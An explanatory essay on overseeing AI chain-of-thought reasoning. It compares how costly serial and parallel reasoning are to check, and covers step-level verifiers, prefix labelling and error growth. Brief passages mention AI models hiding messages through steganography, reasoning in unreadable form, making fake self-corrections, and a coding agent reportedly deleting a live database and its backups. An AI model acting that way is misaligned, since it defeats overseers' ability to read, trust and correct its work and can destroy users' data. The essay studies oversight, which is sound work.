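# Supervising serial and parallel AI reasoning: when judging one step requires the steps before it

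## Where the question comes from and the terms it needs

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, do much of their problem-solving in writing. A model may write pages of working before it answers a hard question, and a person or a second program can read those pages for errors or for signs of behaviour that the system's owners would not want. How long that reading takes depends a good deal on how much each step relies on earlier ones.

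Suppose one model writes a thousand short answers to unrelated questions, while another writes a single argument a thousand steps long. A checker draws one item at random from each. The first is a question about the boiling point of a solvent, with the model's answer, which she can mark by looking up the boiling point. The second is step 612 of the argument, which reads "Since the second case is impossible, n must be even." She understands every word but cannot mark it, because she would have to search the previous 611 steps to learn what the second case was and whether the model really ruled it out. Some middle steps, such as "17 × 24 = 408", can be checked without reading the earlier ones.

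The thousand answers are an example of parallel reasoning, which is many separate pieces of thinking that don't use each other's results. The long argument is serial reasoning, a single line of thought in which later steps use the results of earlier ones. A model's chain of thought is the text it writes while working towards an answer. A step is a unit of that chain that a checker can judge, such as a sentence, an inference or an action. The prefix is the task together with all the steps up to a given point. The overseer is the person or system responsible for judging the reasoning, and may have a helper, an AI that supplies context, judges steps or points out flaws.

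### Cheap thinking in large amounts

The worry about step 612 comes from an exchange on LessWrong, an online forum that hosts much of the discussion of AI safety. In *Before smart AI, there will be many mediocre or specialized AIs*, Lukas Finnveden (2023) tried to estimate how much thinking the world could get from AI systems around the time they became useful for research. Finnveden was a research analyst at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, and wrote in a personal capacity.

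His argument starts from the fact that training a model takes far more computation than running it. Computation is measured in FLOP, single arithmetic operations, and text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Running a model with *p* parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, takes some multiple of *p* FLOP per token, say *kp*. Under the Chinchilla scaling laws, a rule of thumb for training efficiently, the model is trained on *mp* tokens, where *m* is about 20. Each training token takes roughly three times as much computation as a token in ordinary use, so training takes 3*kmp*² FLOP in all. If training lasts *N* seconds, the developer must own hardware that performs 3*kmp*²/*N* FLOP per second. The same hardware can then run the finished model at 3*mp*/*N* tokens per second. This rate increases with *p*, so a developer who trains a bigger model in the same time can produce more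 text with it per second.

Finnveden estimated that a model trained for a year on about a quarter of the world's AI chips as of 2023 could generate 23 million tokens per second, or roughly 500,000 streams at 50 tokens per second each. He was not sure that tasks could be divided well enough to keep so many streams busy, since some work has to wait for the result of earlier work. He also pointed out that serial and parallel reasoning can be combined. A model writes its tokens one after another but reads a long text all at once, so an AI could split into ten copies, follow ten lines of thought, merge by reading all ten, and repeat.

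The number matters because it far exceeds the number of human AI researchers. If AI systems produce that many tokens, their total contribution to AI research will overtake that of humans while the average token is still worth much less than a second of a researcher's thought. Most of the collective's intelligence would then have to come from the volume of tokens. Individual systems might think for a very long time, using many more explicit thoughts than a skilled person would need. They might also break work into small subtasks and delegate them, or generate huge numbers of candidate solutions and pick the best. The post therefore already included both serial reasoning, in the form of long individual thinking, and parallel reasoning, in the form of mass generation of candidates, though Finnveden did not yet ask whether one would be harder to check than the other.

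He took this to be fairly good news for safety. If each small piece of output is mediocre by expert standards, it will rarely contain a leap that a human could not have made, so humans can supervise it. He added a caveat that still applies. AI systems and people have different strengths, and on a topic where a system is far better than any person, people might fail to follow its reasoning even when they read it token by token.

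### Two meanings of "process-based"

Whether the text stays readable depends on how developers train these systems. In end-to-end training, developers adjust the whole system at once according to the quality of its final output, so nothing rewards readable intermediate work. Finnveden worried that groups of AIs trained this way might exchange raw lists of numbers instead of sentences, or might keep writing English but use steganography, which means hiding messages inside innocent-looking text.

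The alternative he discussed is called "process-based", and he distinguished two senses of the term that are easy to confuse. In the stronger sense, it describes how developers build the system. They train each component individually and connect the components so that what passes between them remains legible. In the weaker sense, it describes only what the training feedback is based on. The AI recommends actions, and the overseer scores a recommendation by thinking hard about it, perhaps after a long investigation with AI advice, rather than by trying it out to see what happens. When no score is due, people may carry out the recommendation without such careful oversight.

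When a model submits a change to a program, a reviewer can run the program and reward the model if the tests pass. This is outcome feedback, which is training feedback based only on the final result. The reviewer can instead read the change and reward the model if the change looks correct. This is process feedback, which is based on judging the reasoning or the proposal without waiting for results. A reviewer can give process feedback in this sense on a proposal whose internal working she has never seen, as long as she judges the case for it and does not test it. The system that wrote the proposal might still have been trained end to end, in which case it would not meet the stronger definition at all.

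The advantage of the weaker kind is that training on it gives an AI no incentive to affect the world except through proposals that look good to people. Finnveden acknowledged that it does not solve inner alignment, the problem that a trained system may end up pursuing something other than what its training rewarded. It is also burdensome, since a team that took it seriously would have to approve code without running it.

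He thought the burden would be easiest to bear with groups of individually weak AIs. Developers would need the demanding judgements only for a final round of training, because the components would already have most of the ability. Besides, a good suggestion from weak systems should usually break down into reasons that a human can follow, because otherwise it is hard to see how those systems found it. That last argument is plausible, but it leaves out length. A breakdown into a thousand easy steps may exist and still be more than an overseer can get through, and an overseer who samples only a few steps runs into the problem with step 612.

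### The review and the reply

LessWrong users hold an annual review of posts from an earlier year. *The 2023 LessWrong Review* (Raemon, 2024) opened the round for 2023 on 4 December 2024, and the results appeared on 6 February 2025. *Voting Results for the 2023 Review* ranks Finnveden's post 98th out of a little over 200. The review that prompted his concession and his reply to it most likely both date from that winter.

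The reviewer agreed with the central point that AIs might matter because of their quantity, cost and speed before they were broadly better than people. But since 2023 OpenAI had released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, and extra computation at the time of use now seemed to improve the quality of what a model could do as well as the quantity. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* describes the chart that came with o1's announcement, which showed scores on a hard mathematics benchmark rising both with more reinforcement learning (training by reward) and with more computation used on the problem at hand. The reviewer therefore doubted that "lots of mediocre thinking" was still the right picture, but partly withdrew this objection in a footnote because developers were often just sampling many complete attempts and keeping the best.

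Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* discusses experiments in which researchers ran a model tens, hundreds or thousands of times on each problem and took its best solution. It notes that this strategy is practical where checking a candidate takes little effort. The strategy, which is almost purely parallel reasoning, depends on that condition, and long serial reasoning may not meet it.

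Finnveden replied that he would still count some forms of long thinking as mediocre thinking that adds up to something better, as his post had done. He cared more about whether the safety benefits would remain, and gave four reasons for thinking they probably would.

If developers do little end-to-end training of models that think at length, supervision stays fairly easy, because all the thinking is in English and each leap of logic is weak compared with what the human supervisors can do. End-to-end training of long thinking is expensive, so developers might not do it by default, or might be able to give it up for safety without losing too much. Even if they do train this way, the thinking might remain readable in practice. And if a model reaches good recommendations by thinking in English or something close to it, there should be a summary of the argument that people can understand. Overseers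 could then reward the model for arguments they recognise as good, without testing the recommendations in the world. This argument from summaries relies on process feedback in the weaker sense, while the argument from expense relies on the stronger sense.

By then OpenAI had also announced results for o3, o1's successor. Finnveden thought o3 might involve enough end-to-end training to mostly contradict the first two reasons, which were that supervision is easy without such training and that cost is a deterrent. He had some basis for this, since *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety* notes that OpenAI had been open about using reinforcement learning on chains of thought to improve this series of models. He guessed that the other two reasons still held. He had no experiment to support either, and the argument depends more on them if the first two fail.

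He then added, in parentheses, a caveat that was not in the 2023 post. He said serial thinking is slightly harder to supervise than parallel thinking of the same mediocre quality, because "you may not be able to evaluate a random step in the middle" without first taking in the earlier context. He guessed that developers could train AIs to help with this "without adding too much extra risk".

### How far a model runs before anyone checks

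In the same reply, Finnveden proposed a cleaner way to state the whole argument. He suggested that the total computation spent on running models is a poor guide to danger, and that danger rises more with the amount of computation done between one check and the next. He offered several measures of that amount.

"FLOP until human-interpretable information bottleneck" measures how much computation a system does before its reasoning has to pass through something a person can read. As long as models reason in plain English and hide nothing in it, this is the computation in a single forward pass, the run through the network that produces one token. It could become enormous if developers trained models to think in unreadable form and, in his example, output one English paper a week. Judging from the chains of thought OpenAI had shown for o1, he guessed that the model had left the measure unchanged,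 though he was not sure. Researchers have since worked on a related quantity, opaque serial depth, which concerns how much step-by-step computation a model can do out of sight.

"FLOP until feedback" counts the computation a model does before it gets feedback on its answer. In pre-training, when a model learns to predict text, feedback follows every token, so the figure depends only on the model's size. In later training on whole problems, it also grows with the length of the chain of thought. A variant, "FLOP until outcome-based feedback", excludes process feedback in the weaker sense and counts computation until the model gets feedback on results. He thought it plausible that o1 and o3 thought for much longer than earlier models before getting feedback, and guessed that the most outcome-based feedback in their training came from running code to see whether it passed tests.

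In *The FIL Hypothesis*, Rozanov, Dutta and colleagues (2026) have since treated the wait for a verification signal as a separate scaling dimension. They measure this wait in time, whereas Finnveden counts computation, and they write about engineering kernels (low-level computing routines), not about safety.

Suppose each short answer and each step of the long argument takes *c* FLOP. Both piles of work then take 1,000*c* in total, but they differ in how much compute the model uses before it gets feedback. This is *c* if a trainer scores each short answer, and 1,000*c* if a trainer scores only the conclusion of the long argument. Scoring every step of the argument would reduce it to *c*, but somebody would then have to score step 612, and the measure doesn't include what that judge must read to do so.

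Finnveden's caveat fills that gap with three claims, each of which could be wrong independently of the others. First, he claims that a judge may be unable to assess a step from the middle of a chain without the context before it. Whether this is true depends on what makes a step correct. Second, he claims that this makes serial reasoning only slightly harder to supervise, which seems doubtful for a chain in which every step draws on hundreds of others. Third, he guesses that trained helpers can make up the difference without much added risk, although an overseer who needs a helper to supply the missing context relies partly on the helper's account of the chain.

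## What the correctness of a step depends on

Finnveden's first claim, that a judge may need the earlier context, holds for some questions about a step and fails for others, as a school problem shows. A tank contains 600 litres. It drains at 20 litres a minute while a hose refills it at 5. How long does it take to empty? A model answers in three steps:

1. The rates add up to 20 + 5 = 25 litres a minute.
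2. The tank starts with 600 litres.
3. It is therefore empty after 600 / 25 = 24 minutes.

Step 1 is wrong, because the hose adds water while the drain removes it. The tank loses 15 litres a minute, so the right answer is 600 / 15 = 40 minutes. A judge who sees step 3 without the other steps is making an isolated judgement. Taken alone, the step has no fault, because the division is right and dividing a volume by a rate gives a time. Once she sees the task and step 1, she can tell that step 3 is an inherited error, a step that follows correctly from an earlier wrong step.

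Inherited errors are common. In *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*, Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025) labelled every step in 607 model-written solutions to maths problems. They counted 764 steps with a mistake of their own and 741 that were sound in themselves but relied on a wrong earlier step. A perfect judge that saw each step alone would have passed about half of these faulty steps, and probably more, since some of the other 764 misused an earlier value, which the judge would not have seen. The counts are approximate because GPT-4o had planted the errors in 190 of the solutions, another model did the labelling, and the researchers found problems in 5 of the 71 error labels they checked by hand.

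### Four questions about one step

Researchers disagree about which criteria to use when grading reasoning. *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (Lee and Hockenmaier, 2025) sorts the criteria in use into groundedness (the step fits the information given), validity (it contains no error), coherence (earlier steps supply what it needs) and utility (it contributes to the right answer). An overseer can ask roughly the same things in plainer terms, namely whether the step is true, whether it follows from its premises and whether it helps. If the step is an action, the overseer also needs to ask whether it is safe to carry out.

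The judge can tell from the task alone that step 3 is false, without reading steps 1 and 2, but she has to solve the problem herself, which she may not be able to do if it is hard. Other statements can be checked with an encyclopaedia and nothing from the chain, such as Lee and Hockenmaier's example of a false step, that Albert Einstein died in 1965 (he died in 1955). Checking whether a step is true often requires little context but a lot of outside knowledge or work.

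Whether a step follows depends on its premises, the earlier steps and given facts that it uses. Step 3 follows from its premises, the 600 litres and the 25 litres a minute. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) recommends mechanical checks of validity wherever they exist, such as redoing the arithmetic, running a formal proof through a proof checker or replaying an agent's tool calls. These checks are worth having, but all three steps of the tank solution would pass an arithmetic check, because the solution adds 20 and 5 correctly when it should not have added them at all.

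A model's conclusion can follow from its premises without being true, and this happens often enough that *Investigating the Shortcomings of LLMs in Step-by-Step Legal Reasoning* (2025) has separate classes for correct and wrong conclusions drawn from false premises.

The question "Does it help?" has two meanings in the literature. The first is whether the step lies on a path to the solution. In the Game of 24, for example, a player might have to make 24 from 4, 5, 6 and 7. Opening with 5 + 7 = 12 helps, because 12 − 6 = 6 and 6 × 4 = 24. Opening with 5 + 4 = 9 is also correct arithmetic, but the player can't reach 24 from there. The second meaning is whether the step makes success likely. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) defines the quality of a step this way, as Pr(final answer is correct | *x*, *s*₁ … *s*ₜ), where *x* is the problem and the *s* are the steps so far. Labellers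 usually estimate this probability by having a model finish the solution several times from that point and counting the right answers.

That probability can be high even after a false step. If the model corrects step 1 of the tank problem in seven continuations out of ten, step 1 scores 0.7. The probability also depends on which model finishes the solution. *Beyond the First Error* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2025) used two models to label the same 1,000 solutions by this method. Their labels matched on only 79% of the steps, and matched less often as the solutions got longer. So judging whether a step helps requires the task, the prefix and some idea of the solver that will continue from there.

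The field's tools often mix a step's correctness with its usefulness. A step verifier is a model trained to score each step of a chain, and most papers call it a process reward model. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) notes that some researchers use that name for a model that estimates future success and others for one that judges correctness. *Error Typing for Smarter Rewards* (2025) gives each step one label for its mathematics and another for consistency with earlier steps. A third label requires the step to be both free of error and the best contribution to the solution, so a correct but roundabout step fails it. A right final answer doesn't show that the steps were correct either. Lee and Hockenmaier cite ProcessBench, a benchmark in which 51.8% of the solutions with right answers to olympiad-level problems contained flawed working.

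Judging whether a step is safe usually requires the most context. *ToolSafe* (Mou, Xue and colleagues, 2026) studies agents, which are models that act through tools such as email or a file system. It defines the verdict on an action as *y*ₜ = *f*(*a*ₜ, *H*ₜ, *u*, *T*), where *a*ₜ is the proposed action, *H*ₜ is everything the agent has done and seen so far, *u* is the user's request and *T* describes the tools. The history is needed because it can show where an instruction came from. Emailing a client list to a particular address is fine if the user asked for it, but it is data theft if the instruction came from a web page the agent read along the way.

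In *StepGuard*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) built training data around this point. They generated runs that were identical up to one step and then split into an unsafe action and two safe alternatives, one that declined and one that completed the task another way. They also added harmless runs that used the same tools, so that a guard model could not learn to treat a tool itself as a sign of danger.

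Filters designed for single messages do badly at judging steps that depend on earlier ones. In Mou and colleagues' tests on one set of agent runs, Qwen3Guard, a filter for prompts and replies, caught 1.7% of the unsafe tool calls. A guard they trained to reason over the history caught 89.5%. The two models differ in training as well as purpose, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of using the history.

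### Kinds of dependence

The most visible kind of dependence is wording that refers back to earlier steps. A judge who sees only "Divide the first figure by that" can't tell which numbers are meant. Writing "Divide 600 by 25" instead makes the step readable, but the judge still can't tell where the 25 came from.

Dependence on premises is therefore harder to remove. Lee and Hockenmaier give the example of a step that reads "Next, we add 42 to 16", with no earlier explanation of the 42. The addition is trivial, but the judge can't approve the step because she doesn't know what the 42 refers to.

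Some steps rely on where the work stands. "Open the drain" is a sensible instruction if the drain is shut and a pointless one if it is already open. Every earlier opening and closing bears on the answer, yet the judge only needs the outcome, and a line reading "drain: shut" would do. (A bounded record of this sort, passed along in place of the full history, is called carried state.)

A judge needs to know a step's purpose to decide whether the step helps. Calculating the area of the water's surface is wasted effort in the drainage problem but necessary if the question is about evaporation.

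Whether a step is correct also depends on whether it is a guess or a supposition. A model may write "Suppose the hose is off. Then the tank empties in 30 minutes." The second sentence is correct under the supposition but false of the actual tank. A judge who starts reading there will mark it wrong. A judge who misses where the supposition ends may let a later step use the 30 minutes as a finding. Guesses cause a similar problem, because "about half an hour, to be checked" is not an error even if the check later gives 40 minutes.

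Whether a step is good enough can depend on how its result is used later. Suppose the hose delivers 5.3 litres a minute and the model rounds this to 5. The answer changes from about 41 minutes to 40, which is fine for someone planning a break but too coarse for a controller that must shut the drain before the pump runs dry. If the task doesn't say what the figure is for, the judge may need to see later steps as well as the whole prefix.

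Finally, some effects matter only when added together. Suppose an agent that controls the hose repeatedly raises the inflow by 1 litre a minute. Each increase is harmless alone, but after fifteen the inflow equals the outflow and the tank never empties, though no single increase looks like the mistake. *Reassembling Distributed Risk* (2026) cites studies of tool-using agents in which safety failures arose from a sequence of actions rather than any single one.

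### Deleting an old backup

A single short action can involve most of these dependences. Suppose an agent maintaining a company's database proposes, at action 290 in its log, to delete last week's backup. The deletion is correct only if someone has already verified the new backup. Suppose also that the agent made the new backup at action 40, and at action 55 restored it on a test machine and compared it with the live data. Action 55 is the premise for the deletion, and a judge who sees it will be inclined to approve.

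She still needs to know that nothing happened to the new backup between actions 56 and 289, since the agent may have moved it, overwritten it or filled the disk it was on. She also needs to know which backup "last week's" refers to, and whether the old backup now holds the only copy of data the agent has since removed from the live database. She can't learn any of this from the deletion itself, which looks the same in all these cases.

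*AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* (Chandler, 2026) reports an account by Jeremy Crane, chief executive of the software company PocketOS. Crane says a coding agent ran into mismatched credentials during routine work in a test environment and tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, which held the live database and its backups. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* adds that, by Crane's account, the hosting provider's interface let a single call wipe a volume and its backups without confirmation.

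The location of the backups should have stopped the deletion. This was a fact about the provider's servers, so it would be in the agent's log only if the agent had looked it up. If the agent hadn't, a judge could read every earlier step and still lack the information she needed, and the right verdict would be that the agent should check.

### The smallest sufficient context

Suppose a careful judge is asked one fixed question about a step *s*, whose history *h* is the task and everything before the step. Let *V*(*s* | *C*) be the verdict she reaches when she sees only part *C* of the history. *C* is sufficient if *V*(*s* | *C*) = *V*(*s* | *h*), and the smallest such part is the smallest sufficient context. The judge must be free to answer "cannot tell". Otherwise, a judge who always answers "correct" would need no context for any step that happened to be correct.

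The judge needs different information for different questions about step 3, so the question has to stay fixed. To judge whether step 3 is true, she needs only the task. To judge whether it follows, she needs the volume and the 25 from step 1. To establish that it is an inherited error, she needs both step 1 and the task, because the task shows that the 25 is wrong.

Mukherjee and colleagues define a step's premises in nearly the same way, as a minimal set of earlier steps from which a judge can verify the step. If any member of the set is removed, the judge can no longer verify it. Their definition concerns only verification, while smallest sufficient context applies to any of the four questions, including whether an action is safe.

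This context is often much smaller than the prefix because a step normally uses only the results of earlier work. If someone has already checked a long derivation that ends in "the net rate is 15", the judge of the next step can use that rate and ignore the derivation. Mukherjee and colleagues represented 1,370 solutions as graphs, with a link from each premise to the step that uses it. The solutions averaged 7.3 steps and 10.4 links, or about 1.4 links per step, while a step in a solution of that length has on average just over three steps before it.

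In the same graphs, the longest path of dependence in a solution was about 6 steps out of 7.3, so nearly every step mattered indirectly. A judge who trusts the premises needs only one or two earlier steps, but ruling out an inherited error may require going back almost to the beginning. These are short solutions to textbook-style problems, and the proportions could be quite different in an argument of a thousand steps.

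However, the text does not mark the smallest sufficient context for a step. Mukherjee and colleagues' main method shows a model the problem, the whole chain so far and the step, and asks it to list the step's premises. The judge may then read less, but only because a model has already read everything up to that step. They also tried asking about each earlier step separately. The number of questions then grows with the square of the chain's length, and the models tended to count steps that the current step depended on only indirectly. On correct solutions to school problems, the share of GPT-4o's listed premises that were correct fell from 89% with the main method to 75% with separate questions, although it missed fewer of the true premises.

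The judge also can't tell in advance because a later action may cancel an earlier one. Action 55 settles the backup question only if nothing undid it, and to know that, she has to look through the 234 actions in between or trust someone who has. She may therefore need to read everything to identify the smallest sufficient context, even if it is only one line long.

### Labelling prefixes instead of steps

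When a step can't be clearly judged apart from its history, one option is to label the whole prefix, meaning all the steps up to that point. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026) do this in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*. They call a step erroneous if its conclusion is false or does not follow from the earlier steps. They argue that steps after the first error inherit it, which makes their individual correctness ill-defined. They therefore give a prefix the label *y* = 1 if it contains any error and *y* = 0 if it contains none.

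Adding text to a prefix can't remove a mistake from it, so *y*(*p*ₜ₊₁) ≥ *y*(*p*ₜ), where *p*ₜ is the prefix ending at step *t*. The label of the whole chain is the maximum of its prefixes' labels, so a single wrong step makes the whole chain wrong. In the tank solution, all three prefixes get a 1. The judge only has to find the first prefix labeled 1 and doesn't have to decide whether step 3 is itself wrong.

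The definition also lets a developer train a step verifier without paying people to label steps. Jia and colleagues train the verifier using only whether each final answer was right, so it has to learn which prefixes contain errors. The obvious method is to give every prefix an error score, use the highest as the score for the chain, and compare that with the outcome. This failed because the last prefix contains all the others, so the verifier learned to give scores near zero until the final step and judge the whole solution there.

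Their remedy is a weighted average, Σ *w*ₜ*e*ₜ, in which *e*ₜ is the estimated probability that prefix *t* contains an error and the weight *w*ₜ is proportional to exp(*e*ₜ/*α*). Prefixes with higher *e*ₜ therefore count for more, but every prefix gets some of the training signal. For two prefixes scored 0.1 and 0.9, the weighted average is about 0.65 at *α* = 1 and 0.89 at *α* = 0.2, compared with 0.5 for a plain average and 0.9 for the maximum.

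A step's label can be well defined and still very hard to assign. On ProcessBench, a verifier must locate the first wrong step in a solution or recognise that there isn't one. A 7-billion-parameter verifier that used no human step labels averaged 40.2 out of 100, compared with 38.1 for the best rival that also used none. It found the first error in 51% of faulty solutions to school problems, but in 11% of those to olympiad problems.

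The rule causes problems even when a chain never backtracks. If a model makes a false remark at step 5 of a thousand and never uses it, the remaining 995 prefixes are all labelled 1, and an overseer can't tell from the labels that the main argument is sound. The labels also don't distinguish a step that inherits an error from one that adds a new error. Jia and colleagues acknowledge a separate problem with outcome labels, which is that a model sometimes reaches the right answer by flawed reasoning. When they replaced a fifth of the correct training solutions with flawed ones still labelled correct, the average score in that setup fell only from 64.3 to 62.0.

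### Chains that repair their own mistakes

Persistence fits badly with models that go back over their work. Suppose the tank solution continues:

4. Wait, the hose works against the drain, so the net rate is 20 − 5 = 15.
5. The tank is empty after 600 / 15 = 40 minutes.

The answer is right and the reasoning behind it is sound, but every prefix is still labeled 1. Jia and colleagues set self-correction aside in a footnote to their main argument. This is a large exception because models that reason at length often make mistakes and then correct them, as Yang and colleagues point out.

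Yang and colleagues tested three existing step verifiers on two sets of solutions with right final answers. Solutions in the first set had no errors, while in the second the model had made mistakes and repaired them. The verifiers judged whether each solution was correct. From the first set to the second, accuracy fell from 0.98 to 0.88 for one verifier, from 0.93 to 0.59 for another, and from 0.79 to 0.27 for the third. Part of the drop reflects a disagreement about what "correct" should mean rather than a fault in the persistence rule, since a verifier that applied the rule perfectly would reject every repaired solution. The verifier with the worst result was also trained on estimated chances of success, not first-error labels.

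They propose two rules instead. "Error propagation" counts a step as incorrect if it builds on a wrong step, and "error cessation" counts a step as correct if it corrects the mistake or starts a new, error-free approach. A verifier trained on these labels scored 0.83 at classifying single steps, compared with 0.77 for the next best, but the test solutions came from the team's own generator.

Jia and colleagues outline a different fix in an appendix but did not test it. They treat the reasoning as a graph linking each conclusion to what it derives from, delete whatever the model has retracted, and judge only the derivation that remains active. The labels for the tank solution are as follows.

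| Step | Prefix label, errors persist (Jia and colleagues) | Step label (Yang and colleagues) | Active derivation (Jia and colleagues' sketch) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. 20 + 5 = 25 | error | incorrect | error |
| 2. The tank starts with 600 litres | error | neither rule applies | error |
| 3. 600 / 25 = 24 | error | incorrect | error |
| 4. Wait, 20 − 5 = 15 | error | correct | no error |
| 5. 600 / 15 = 40 | error | correct | no error |

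Yang and colleagues' scheme doesn't cover step 2, which comes after a mistake but doesn't build on it, correct it or start a new approach. Any sensible judge would call step 2 correct, but would need to know that it doesn't use step 1.

Labels based on the chance of success err in the opposite direction, because they can mark a faulty step 1 as good when the model later fixes it. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) uses a language model to look for explicit corrections. If a later step corrects step 1, that continuation no longer counts in step 1's favour.

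The active derivation seems the best of these ideas for an overseer, who mostly wants to know whether the surviving argument holds. But using it requires deciding what the model has retracted, and the model's own remarks are a poor guide. *First Try Matters* (2025) finds that reasoning models rarely change their answer when they re-examine a solution after reaching one. *FoE* (2026) separates true corrections from refusals to correct and from fake corrections, in which the model appears to fix an error but the error remains. In the solutions a model writes after its first, refusals and fake corrections outnumber true corrections.

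Even a true correction can be incomplete. Step 4 withdraws the 25 but not the 24 minutes derived from it. If step 9 schedules a worker to arrive after 24 minutes, it relies on the old error, and a judge who trusted the "Wait" in step 4 would have no reason to look for it.

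## What checking costs for separate outputs and for one chain

A judge who wants to know whether the 24 minutes in step 9 came from a withdrawn figure has to reread the earlier steps. The next judge, sent to step 10, has to do the same, so the total rereading grows quickly.

Suppose a share *p* of a large pile of separate outputs is bad, and an overseer checks *k* of them at random. Each check lands on a good output with probability 1 − *p*, so she finds at least one bad output with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. If 1% of the outputs are bad and she checks 300, this is about 95%. Checking 300 works about as well for a pile of a million outputs as for ten thousand. If she finds nothing wrong in the 300, she can be fairly confident that no more than about 1% of the pile is bad. She can also divide the 300 outputs among any number of colleagues.

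Now suppose she is checking a chain of *n* steps, and judging a step requires reading every step before it. A reviewer assigned step *t* reads steps 1 through *t*. If every step is equally likely to be assigned, a reviewer reads (1 + 2 + … + *n*)/*n* = (*n* + 1)/2 steps on average, or about 500 when *n* is 1,000. Three hundred reviewers, each new to the chain, therefore read about 150,000 steps in total, 150 times the length of the chain.

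One reader who checks the whole chain in order reads only 1,000 steps, because she already knows what came before each one. If ten reviewers check 100 steps each, the first reads 100 steps, the second reads 200 because she needs the first 100 as background, and the tenth reads all 1,000. Together they read 5,500 steps and finish no sooner than the single reader would.

These figures are for the worst case. A reviewer who is given a step's premises and trusts them has far less to read, but she will miss any errors the step inherits from them.

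Random checks are also bad at finding a single decisive flaw. If only one of 1,000 steps contains the flaw, 300 different steps chosen at random have a 30% chance of including it, and a 95% chance would take 950 checks. A reviewer who also judges the earlier steps as she reads them may catch a flaw anywhere up to her own step. But she is then doing the start-to-end reader's work, and 300 reviewers doing this would mostly repeat one another. Repeatedly halving the chain to locate the flaw is quicker, but only if someone can tell which half contains it.

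### What one error does

A single bad output among 1,000 separate ones is as hard to find as a single bad step in a chain of 1,000, but missing it usually matters less. At an error rate of 0.1%, 1,000 separate outputs contain about one bad one, and people can still use the other 999. A chain that needs all 1,000 steps succeeds with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, if errors are independent and the model never repairs them. The chance that all 1,000 separate outputs are correct is also about 37%, but people seldom need every one to be correct.

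| Outputs or steps | Reading per random check, separate outputs | Average reading per random check, chain | Expected bad outputs at a 0.1% error rate | Chance that the chain has no error at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 5.5 | 0.01 | 99% |
| 100 | 1 | 50.5 | 0.1 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 500.5 | 1 | 37% |
| 10,000 | 1 | 5,000.5 | 10 | 0.005% |

To succeed 95% of the time, a 1,000-step chain would need an error rate of about one in 20,000.

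Real chains can do better than this because models repair some mistakes. If a model repairs nine errors in ten, the effective error rate drops to 0.01% per step and the 1,000-step chain succeeds about 90% of the time. Some steps may also be dead ends or remarks that the conclusion doesn't use. If only 300 steps have to be right, the chain succeeds about 74% of the time even without repairs.

*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) reports that an error at one step makes an error at the next more likely. The share of chains with no errors is still 37% if 0.1% is the error rate for a step when every earlier step is right. But if 0.1% is an average over all steps, including those after an error, the share is higher because the same number of errors falls on fewer chains. For example, if errors come in groups of ten, about 90% of chains have none.

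The same paper models the error rate as rising along the chain, *ε*(*d*) = *ε*₀ + *γd*/*L*. Here *ε*₀ is the starting rate, *d* is the number of steps so far and *γ* measures how fast the model's attention to earlier text weakens. *L* is the number of steps over which the model can accurately track a situation it has described itself, which the paper puts at around a hundred, even for models that can take in a hundred thousand tokens. If the rate rose from 0.1% to 0.3% over 1,000 steps, the chance of an error-free chain would be about 13%.

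Extra steps can also help, which the simple formula leaves out. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, reports that accuracy first rises with the length of the reasoning, then peaks and falls. It may rise because the added steps do necessary work or catch mistakes. The survey also notes that wrong answers often come with longer chains, but length may not be the cause, since hard problems may lead to both long chains and errors.

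### Errors that add up and errors that grow

So far we have treated each step as either right or wrong. When a chain passes an estimate from step to step, an error also has a size, which later steps can change.

In *How Does Chain-of-Thought Supervision Teach Models to Reason?*, Takanami and Pehlevan (2026) study this in a model simple enough to analyse mathematically. They train it to imitate gradient descent, a method that improves an estimate by repeated small corrections, using worked examples with a limited number of steps. They then let it continue for more steps than the examples had. In the cases where it fails, its drift *z* in one direction follows

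*z*ₜ₊₁ = *rz*ₜ + *b*,

where *b* is what each step adds and *r* is the multiple of the old drift that it carries forward.

If *r* is 1, the drift after *t* steps is *bt* and the squared error grows as *t*², which Takanami and Pehlevan call error accumulation. If *r* is larger than 1, each step magnifies the existing drift and the error grows exponentially, which they call error amplification. With *b* = 1, the drift after 100 steps is 100 if *r* is 1 and about 2,600 if *r* is 1.05. If *r* is 0.95, the drift levels off near 20 because each step shrinks the existing drift.

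How the error grows depends on how much worked reasoning the model saw in training and how many data points came with each problem. With few data points per problem, more worked reasoning at first made the error grow exponentially instead of accumulating steadily. With still more, the error stayed bounded, and eventually the model learned the correct procedure and could continue it beyond the length of its examples. Two less simplified attention models also got worse before they got better, although in one of them the boundary between steady accumulation and exponential growth was blurred.

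These models adjust lists of numbers and don't write arguments, so the results give no growth rate for a chain of thought. They do show that two systems can perform about equally well over ten steps and very differently over a thousand, so an overseer should treat a good record on short chains as weak evidence about long ones.

*Limited Reasoning Space* (2026) derives a similar formula for reasoning in language models, in which small random errors can grow at every step even if the chain starts with no errors. *Quantifying the Stability of Multi-Step Reasoning via Error Amplification* (2026) proposes training models to keep an "error amplification factor" low. If this works on real tasks, developers will have some control over how fast errors grow.

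### When separate outputs are harder to supervise

The separate outputs look easy to supervise partly because their errors are unrelated in the example. When one model writes all the outputs, one misconception can cause errors in many of them. An average of one bad output per thousand might mean 99 clean batches of a thousand, followed by one with 100 bad outputs. Random checks still measure the share of bad outputs within a batch, if the checker can recognise them, but a clean batch is weak evidence that the next will be clean. A checker built on the same model may share the misconception and miss the errors.

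Shared errors also undermine majority voting, where a system generates many answers and picks the most common one. Suppose 101 answers to a yes-or-no question each have a 60% chance of being right. The majority is right about 98% of the time if their errors are independent, but only 60% of the time, the same as a single answer, if they all go wrong together.

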